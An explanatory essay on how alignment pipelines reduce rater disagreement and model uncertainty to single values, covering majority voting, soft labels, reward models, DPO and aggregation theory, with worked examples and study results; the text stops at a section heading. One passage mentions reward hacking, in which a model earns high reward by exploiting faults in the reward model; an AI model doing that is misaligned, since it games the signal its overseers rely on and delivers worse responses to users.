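# How alignment pipelines reduce uncertainty to single values, and what this costs

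## The stages of the pipeline and what a single value leaves out

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers add these behaviours in further training, called post-training, and then test whether the model has learned them. An alignment pipeline is the series of steps that carry human judgements of good and bad responses into training and then into test results.

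Uncertainty enters throughout an alignment pipeline. People disagree about which of two responses is better. A model that scores responses may be given one unlike anything in its training data, and a model that passes a test on one attempt can fail it on the next. A probability distribution, which is a set of possible values with a probability for each, would fully describe any of these situations. Most pipelines pass on a single value instead, called a point estimate. A collapse is a step that replaces a distribution with a point estimate. Many collapses do no harm, but identifying the harmful ones requires some knowledge of how the pipeline works.

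### From opinions to a verdict

The classic pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, collect comparisons between responses, fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, and then optimise the language model against it. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final optimisation, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Pipelines have grown since then. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward now often comes from that check, and some developers train several specialist models (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3) before distilling them into one. Developers still use preferences for qualities that no program can check. Production teams also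 repeat the stages, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data, the test prompts and the reward model.

Preference data come from people who read a prompt and two responses and choose one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the ratings went into training only as "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength of preference in training by requiring a larger gap between the two scores when raters saw a larger difference in quality. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk with scale.

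Often several people judge the same pair of responses. Suppose five raters compare responses A and B to one prompt, and three prefer A while two prefer B. Under majority voting, the pair enters the training set as "A chosen, B rejected". A second pair, on which all five raters prefer A, gets the same label.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent deployments deliberately take the majority vote and disregard the vote shares as noise. A soft label instead records the share of raters behind each option. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that this takes little work. If 60% of raters prefer response A, the data still list A as the chosen response, with 0.6 beside it. In one of the paper's datasets, a tie counts as half a vote for each side.

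| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Soft label for A | Reward gap that fits the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | A | 1.0 | no finite value |
| 4 to 1 | A | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 3 to 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The last column comes from the next stage. A reward model is a model, usually itself built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how numbers turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

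$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs.

Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the gap. If the five votes enter training separately, or as a soft label, the average loss on the 3 to 2 pair is $-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, which gives a gap of about 0.41. With the majority label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the same as for the 5 to 0 pair, and it has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice the gap stays finite, because developers usually train for a single pass over the data and because one set of weights has to fit every pair. But the label does nothing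 to keep the gap smaller for the contested pair than for the unanimous one. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a 60% preference, but the majority vote discards the 60% before the formula is applied.

Next, developers optimise the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy and the symbol $\pi$. They want high reward without too much drift from the model they started with, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is

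$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

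$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal policy takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. (Their own method runs this equation backwards and trains the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. It needs the same labels, so it inherits whatever the vote did to them.)

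Suppose the reward gap for the 3 to 2 pair is the correct 0.41 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy produces A one and a half times as often as B, which matches the raters' 60 to 40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so a mild preference becomes a near certainty even with no mistake at the reward stage. Halpern and colleagues point out that a weak penalty magnifies reward mistakes in the same way.

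People are slow and expensive, so language models now do much of the judging. An LLM judge receives instructions, a prompt and one or two responses, and returns a score or a verdict. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including each possible score. Lambert describes the common practice of setting the sampling temperature to zero (greedy decoding) to make ratings steadier. The judge then always returns its most probable token, so its ratings stop varying from run to run, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty of a judge that assigns 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B. Judges also write training labels. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on feedback from a model that follows written principles, the preference between two responses could depend solely on whether the token for A or the token for B had the higher probability.

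The last stage is evaluation. A developer runs the model on a set of test items, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reports the pass rate. If the model would succeed at an item on seven attempts out of ten, the developer still records either a pass or a fail for that item, depending on which attempt counted.

### Disagreement, ignorance and chance

A probability of 0.6 for response A could mean that 60% of people prefer it. It could also come from a reward model that was trained on few similar examples, in a case where nearly everyone would prefer A or nearly everyone would prefer B. Or it could mean that a judge run a hundred times with sampling switched on would choose A about sixty times. A developer should respond differently in each case. Asking more raters gives a more precise estimate of the share of people who prefer A, but does not push that share towards 0 or 1. More training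 data can resolve a reward model's uncertainty, and repeated runs measure how random the judge is.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found researchers reading the same model outputs in two of these ways, as the model's confidence in its answer and as variation among human labels. They ask whether an even spread of probability over a question-answering system's possible answers means that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction, and the distribution alone is not enough to tell.

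The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is older than language models. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the thing measured, which more data can help describe but not remove. Baan and colleagues class doubt about model error as epistemic and human label variation as aleatoric. Usage varies, however, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) uses "genuine epistemic uncertainty" to mean lasting disagreement among annotators.

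Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, think the problem is more than loose wording. They imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses: the answer is always yes, or it is always no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be if defined by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which are meant to be separate, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The boundary between the two also moves in conversation, because the uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks irreducible until the system asks the user what they meant. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) likewise judges the two-way split too crude for language models. The terms are still useful as a reminder to ask what would reduce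 the spread, but for little more.

Rater disagreement has several sources. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats labelling as a measurement and counts disagreement caused by unreliable or hesitant raters as measurement noise. It attributes to the item only the disagreement that would remain if all raters were reliable and confident. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that some raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it.

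The 3 to 2 split probably reflects real disagreement, but five votes are too few to show how much. If all five raters had flipped coins, they would have split 3 to 2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time. And if exactly 60% of the whole population prefers A, a fresh panel of five would still return a majority for B about 32% of the time.

### Summaries and how to score them

The two most important single-number summaries are the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, and the mode, which is the most probable value. They can differ widely. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 10 puts probability 0.4 on a score of 8, 0.3 on a score of 3 and 0.3 on a score of 2. The mode is 8 and the mean is 4.7. Greedy decoding returns 8, and majority voting in effect does too, since the winner of a vote is the mode of the votes.

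A model that reports probabilities has to be checked for calibration, which means that its probabilities match observed frequencies. In Baan and colleagues' example, 90 out of 100 predictions made with probability 0.9 should be correct. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and compares average probability with accuracy in each bin.

This assumes that every item has a right answer, but *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that many items do not. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on every pair in a large set, and a model puts 0.6 on the majority's choice each time. The model matches the raters exactly. When it is scored against majority labels, however, it is right on every pair with only 60% confidence, so the calibration measure rates it as badly underconfident.

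Calibration is also easy to achieve. If half of all items have the label "yes", a model that answers 0.5 every time is calibrated but useless. Such a model does worse on the Brier score than one that separates the items. The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, while separating the items and stating 0.9 or 0.1 with the right frequencies scores 0.09. Reporting probabilities honestly also gives the best expected score. If an event has a 60% chance, stating 0.6 scores 0.24 on average and stating 1.0 scores 0.40. Marking only whether the favoured answer was right would give both forecasts the same score.

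### When one value is enough

The majority label is enough when a developer must show a single response to a user drawn at random from the raters' population and the stakes are equal either way. The developer should show A, and knowing the 3 to 2 split would not change that choice. Voting is also sound when raters disagree only by mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues give the conditions for this: raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many RLHF tasks with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions.

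The mean is enough whenever the payoff is linear in the unknown quantity, that is, when each extra unit is worth as much as the one before. The average payoff then depends only on the average value. The objective that developers optimise is linear in the reward, so when the true reward of a response is uncertain, only the mean of its distribution affects the average objective. A richer description of the reward could not improve the policy, provided that average reward is the goal and the means are right.

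The payoff is often a nonlinear function of quality. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a function's values is at most its value at the average if the function bends downwards, and at least that if it bends upwards. Suppose one response has a quality of 5 for certain and another has a quality of 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both have a mean quality of 5, but if the benefit to the user grows only as the square root of quality, the first gives a benefit of 2.24 and the second gives 1.58 on average.

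Reward model training also uses a curved function, the logarithm. Lambert notes that maximising the average probability of the observed choices differs from maximising the average of its logarithm, which the standard loss uses. For example, suppose one model gives the raters' choices on two pairs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives 0.55 to both. The first model has the higher average probability, but the standard loss favours the second because its average logarithm is higher.

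Even where the payoff is linear, picking the highest-scoring response tends to favour responses whose scores are too high. If ten responses all have a true quality of zero, and the reward model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, the highest score will be about 1.5 on average. With a hundred responses it will be about 2.5, though the winner's true quality is still zero. Optimising a policy is a search over vastly more responses, and such errors make reward hacking possible, where a model earns high reward by exploiting faults in the reward. The standard correction pulls each score towards the average, and pulls less reliable scores further. The corrected mean is then enough to choose between responses, but calculating it requires the spread.

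Other steps use the spread of ratings directly. A team with money for a hundred extra ratings would want to use them on the pairs that raters disagreed about, but it cannot identify those pairs from a list of majority labels.

A more capable model later in the pipeline cannot recover the information lost from the votes if it sees only the label. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal never adds information about its source. Five votes can split in six ways, from 5–0 to 0–5, so the split carries at most 2.6 bits, while a label with two values carries at most one.

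But the theorem covers only what reaches later stages through the label, and a reward model also receives the text. If it has trained on many similar pairs whose majorities went different ways, it may assign this one a middling probability. Baan and colleagues allow that models may recover uncertainty this way as a by-product of how they generalise. That probability is still a guess from other items, and a team that has stored the five votes with the label does not need it. Most language datasets, they note, record only one annotation per item, so they have no split votes to consult.

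## Merging several raters' opinions by majority vote

Majority voting is the simplest way to turn several raters' votes on a pair into training data. It works well when raters are all looking for the same right answer and sometimes miss it, but much less well when they want different things. A developer cannot tell from a 3 to 2 split alone which kind of raters produced it.

### The reward gap behind each label

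Reward models minimise cross-entropy loss. If the label gives A a share of $p$, the slope of the loss at a reward gap of $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, and training adjusts the gap to bring the slope to zero. A soft label of 0.6 gives a gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, but a majority label for A sets $p$ to 1, so the slope never reaches zero and the gap widens until something else stops it.

Suppose the gap is limited by a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$, a common form of regularisation. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the gap settles at about 1.6, which gives A a probability of 84%. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it settles at about 3.4, or 97%. Both figures would be the same if the raters had been unanimous. On the five actual votes, the 97% model has an average loss of 1.38, compared with 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing and gives A 50%, and 0.67 for the soft-label model.

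To preserve disagreement among raters, developers can enter the pair once with a soft label, or enter every vote as its own training example, which gives more weight to pairs with more raters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds the option of asking each rater for a probability instead of a choice. If raters score responses on a scale, developers can average the scores, which still leaves one value but lets every rating affect it. If some raters are more careful than others, a statistical model can estimate each rater's reliability.

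A training program can even draw one vote at random for each item on every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected loss is then exactly the soft-label loss. The draws only add noise to training, mostly on items that divide the raters. In their test on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories, soft labels and random draws gave almost identical results. Majority labels lowered accuracy slightly (85.7%, against 86.9% for soft labels) but raised the calibration error from 0.019 to 0.070. Singh and colleagues explain gains of this kind by arguing that the distribution of votes is the correct target and the majority label is an approximation to it.

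When each photograph had only five votes, random draws did slightly better than soft labels, with a log loss of 0.560 against 0.586. Using a soft label means treating the rough estimate from five votes as exact.

### When voting removes noise

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If one of two responses is better and each rater independently picks it 60% of the time, the majority vote of five raters is right 68% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98%. Under these conditions the minority votes are errors, and the vote is meant to discard them.

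Suppose instead that neither response is better and 60% of people prefer A. Panels of five still choose A 68% of the time, and panels of 101 choose it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on many such pairs will therefore estimate the preference for A at 0.68 or 0.98 instead of 0.6. Adding raters to each panel improves the labels in Condorcet's case but distorts them further here. Using one randomly chosen rater per pair avoids the distortion, because about 60% of the labels on similar pairs will favour A.

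The theorem also assumes that raters are right more than half the time and that their errors are independent. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, misleads every rater on one pair in five, no number of votes will bring accuracy above 80%. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that the best rule for merging labels depends on which model of the raters' errors is true.

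A weighted vote can do better than a plain one when raters differ in skill. Suppose three raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and two who are right 90% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be the better response before the vote, the odds in favour of B are now $9^2 / 1.5^3 = 24$ to 1, so the majority is very probably wrong.

In practice nobody knows how skilled the raters are. Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating this in 1979. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label for each possible true answer. The method starts with provisional answers, usually from something like the majority vote. It uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, uses the error rates to revise the probability of each answer, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

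*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item and found that Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. A simpler rule, which raised a rater's weight for agreeing with the consensus, barely improved on majority voting. Mediocre raters agreed with the consensus often enough to reach the same maximum weight as experts. The simulation gave every product a true category and made the votes independent, as Dawid-Skene assumes.

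Preferences may not meet those conditions. Dawid-Skene sorts items into a fixed set of classes, and *AGORA* (2026), a study of how to combine LLM judges, shows that if quality is continuous, some error remains no matter how many items are used. A plain average can then be more accurate. Dawid-Skene also treats differences in values as errors. If a rater consistently prefers what most raters reject, the method will estimate that rater's accuracy at below one half and count their vote for A as evidence for B.

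### Whether the minority is mistaken

Looking at raters' reasons is one way to tell error from real disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) does this with HateXplain, a set of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. Of the 950 test-set posts with split votes, 405 (42.6%) divided raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

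Raters who chose different labels highlighted words that overlapped about as much (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as those highlighted by raters who chose the same label (0.57). If careless reading had caused these splits, the highlights of raters who disagreed should have overlapped less. Some pairs of raters even highlighted identical words but chose different labels. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but disagreed about where offence becomes hatred, though three votes per post are too few to rule out carelessness in any one case.

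Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model. They trained one on majority labels and one on soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and they averaged those outputs.

| Training | Accuracy on hate/offensive splits | Average confidence when wrong on them |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.595 | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 0.605 | 0.648 |
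| One output per rater | 0.553 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made the model less confident in its wrong answers but did not significantly change its accuracy. Raters split two to one on every post in this group, so no label had more than 67% support. When the majority-label model was wrong, its average confidence was above 67%.

They take the flat accuracy as a sign that training methods cannot repair the damage, and recommend changing the annotation itself, for example to a graded scale of harm. The first part of that conclusion is too strong. The majority label was also the answer key, and a perfect model of the raters would pick the same label as the majority. Soft labels therefore had little room to raise accuracy, but they should affect the model's confidence. The separate outputs failed more clearly, because they reduced accuracy on contested posts.

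Other comparisons of classifiers trained on soft labels and majority labels are mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Majority voting tended to label such arguments "none", and a soft-label model found 70.6% of them, compared with 60.8% for a majority-label model. The two models had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in several Arabic dialects, soft labels had more effect on which comments the model and the raters agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. The soft-label models were also only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at telling contested comments from unanimous ones.

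Raters can also accept several responses at once. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysian participants prompts with three responses each and asked whether each response was acceptable. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had approval from two or more raters. In one of the paper's examples, a response can acceptably date Malaysia's independence to either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

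Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval, so the 79% mainly shows that most responses were good enough. The case for distinct cultural viewpoints rests on the participants' written reasons. Preference training also requires only that the losing response be worse, not that it be unacceptable. Ties are the real problem. On 44 of the 107 prompts, no response had more approvals than all the others, so a rule that must name a winner would have to record a preference the participants hadn't expressed.

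Some votes may express no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same material more than once in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses. One person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they judged that 25 reflected no underlying attitude and 14 reflected a view formed on the spot. (They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.)

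In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts are. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the verdict towards leniency. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

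Soft labels do not solve this problem. If five people with no opinion guess and three of them pick A, the label is 0.6, which looks like a mild preference for A. Only asking the same people repeatedly can distinguish guessing from a mild preference.

### Five ways to merge toxicity ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what alignment training loses when it merges ratings by majority vote. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, using a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings. The experiment on merging used the 5,475 toxicity ratings, which covered 1,761 responses with an average of 3.1 raters each.

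They merged these ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version, all of them variants with weakened safety training and 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1. The changes below are relative to the same models before training, pooled across all seven.

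| Ratings used | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, unmerged | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One random rater | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous responses only | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, but it also supplied about three times as many labels. Ali and colleagues do not report how many training examples each method produced, so the last column gives the number of labels available to each method. Its final entry is an estimate based on their finding that raters differed on about 85% of responses. The poor result for unanimous responses may therefore be largely due to a small dataset.

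Averaging also left one label per response, as voting did, but still achieved almost the whole reduction. Neither the shortage of labels nor the use of a single value therefore explains why voting did worse. The loss seems to come from how voting chooses that value.

The five-point scale probably explains much of why voting performed like one random rater. If three raters give scores of 1, 2 and 5, no score is the most common. The experiment broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater. With about three raters per response and five possible scores, ties must have been frequent. Averaging 1, 2 and 5 gives a score that rounds to 3 and reflects all three opinions.

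Averaging loses this advantage on ordinary preference data, where raters choose between two responses. If three raters choose A (counted as 1) and two choose B (counted as 0), the average is 0.6, which rounds to 1, the majority label. Averaging helps here only if the developer keeps the fraction as a soft label.

The same team also tried coarser scales, with all ratings kept. Merging five points into three gave a reduction of 0.225, and a two-point scale without the neutral ratings gave 0.198. Both losses were smaller than the loss from voting.

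A model can reduce toxicity more without matching the raters more closely. If it treated every contested response as toxic, it would do well on this measure while disregarding every rater who found those responses harmless. The scores also come from one model with one definition of toxicity. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with that model's scores 85% of the time across toxicity and emotional awareness. The experiment gives good reason to avoid majority voting when three raters use a five-point scale, but less evidence about how to represent a divided public.

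### Soft labels in preference training

The most direct way to use a soft label in DPO is to put it into the cross-entropy loss, with $\Delta$ as the reward gap that the policy implies. This method, called conservative DPO, fits the vote share. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that a good fit to the votes need not produce good text. It gives a toy problem with 100 possible actions, in which many of the training examples came from a region of low reward. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but the resulting policy's most probable action, which greedy decoding would choose, was still in that region. Ordinary DPO moved the policy towards higher rewards. However, the toy problem fixed $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting, at 1. A smaller $\beta$ would also have moved conservative DPO's policy towards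 higher rewards, without distorting the votes.

The paper's alternative, geometric averaging, multiplies the gap by $2p - 1$ inside the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\Delta\big)$. The multiplier is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.2 for the 3 to 2 pair, and 0 for an evenly split pair, which therefore has no effect on training. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap for the 3 to 2 pair. A negative number means that training narrows the gap.

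| Current gap | Majority label | Soft label (conservative DPO) | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.405 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 |

With a soft label of 0.6, conservative DPO trains the model toward that value and corrects any gap that overshoots it. Geometric averaging instead makes the model learn more slowly from the pair, without limiting the gap. In tests on summarisation, dialogue and planning, geometric averaging produced better responses than binary labels, most clearly where most labels indicated only moderate confidence. Conservative DPO did poorly on such data. However, the soft labels came from scores by Google's PaLM 2-L language model, so the tests don't show how either method handles real disagreement between people.

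Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assumed that each pair has one true preference and estimated it from human votes with a version of Dawid-Skene that allows ties. They then gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, DPO on majority labels won 43.7% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the full method won 46.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the Arena-Hard result for DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

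They also tested the parts of the method separately on Llama:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| With agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| With estimated preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| With both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Giving less weight to contested pairs had almost no effect by itself. Most of the improvement came from better estimates of the label, which is still a single value for each pair. Those estimates also changed which pairs were used for training, because the method leaves out ties. Majority vote classed 12% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 29% for the reliability model. Discarding contested data therefore seems to have helped here, whereas keeping only unanimous responses gave Ali and colleagues their weakest result. That filter was much stricter, removing about 85% of the responses.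 Filtering cannot fully explain the improvement, because removing the pairs raters felt least confident about raised the Arena-Hard result only to 45.2%.

It is also unclear how much the method learned about individual raters. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify them, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one rater. Most results improved there too, even though the ratings in one position could come from several people.

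## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

A soft label keeps the raters' vote share, but a reward model still gives each response a single number. A 60 to 40 vote for A over B fits a reward gap of 0.405, whether everyone finds the two about equally good and picks A slightly more often, or 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. Showing everyone A does almost no harm in the first case, but in the second it gives 40% of people a response they like much less than B.

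Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but its average value is 0.60, compared with 0.94 for B. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly gives A the higher reward, and collecting more votes won't change that.

This reversal depends on people choosing consistently even when they hardly care. Suppose instead that a person picks A over B with probability $\sigma(s\,(u_A - u_B))$, where $u$ is the value that person places on a response and $s$ measures how consistently people choose. At $s = 10$, the people who slightly favour A pick it 73% of the time, while the rest almost always pick B. A then gets 44% of all choices, and B wins. A wins only when $s$ is above about 16. So if raters choose less consistently when they care less, their choices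 carry some information about how strongly they prefer one response.

### The ranking that a reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, and so are the instructions the rater followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, the Borda count is

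$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a small penalty on large rewards, and a model that can give any response any reward. Under these assumptions, $a$ gets a higher learned reward than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

With only two responses, this is the same as a majority vote, but a third response can change the order of the other two. Suppose the 60% rank the responses A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons overall. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, or 70% overall, so B gets the higher reward. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on these votes gives B a lead of about 0.3, so the fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

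The third response happened to help in the earlier example, because B also had the higher average value. But if the 60% ranked the responses A, C, B and the 40% ranked them B, A, C, A would win 80% of its comparisons and B would win 40%, so the order of A and B depends partly on which other responses the raters saw.

The Borda count reflects how strongly a person prefers one response to another only through the number of other responses they rank between the two. It therefore tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though the low-income minority loses far more than the majority gains.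 But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the average value isn't always the right target either.

Using one number per response is harmless if people's opinions vary independently around each response's average value, with the same distribution for every response. The learned reward then ranks responses by average value, which has been proved for most common distributions, including the normal. This guarantee no longer applies when some responses are more divisive than others. It has also been proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Knowing which rater made which choice could help, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing.

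### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. They give every user a value between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that users choose with the formula above, where $s$ measures consistency. The distortion of a training method is the highest average value that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average value of the policy that the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Their bounds use the quantity

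$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is 1.08 at $s=1$ and 5.0 at $s=10$.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least $D(s)$ | at least $D(s)$ |
| RLHF or DPO | at most $D(s)^2$, and at least about $s$ for large $s$ | grows at least exponentially with $s$ |
| Nash learning | $D(s)$ | $D(s)$ |

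The lower bound in the top row holds when there are many possible responses. It comes from a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. At $s = 10$, suppose 4.8% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority almost always votes for its favourite, but the majority's preference is so weak that it votes against that response only 52.5% of the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50. The minority's favourite has five times the average value of any other response, but no method could identify it from the votes.

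RLHF can do much worse when it must stay near the reference policy. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular response C that the policy can almost never produce. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of A and B wrong, the only responses the policy can realistically choose between. Nash learning avoids this by dropping the reward model and looking for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons on average.

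These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF with a drift limit can do when the data match those responses, as they roughly would if a developer collected comparisons on the model's outputs. In the example with values of 0.60 and 0.94, choosing A reduces the value by a factor of 1.57.

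### How optimisation sharpens the gap

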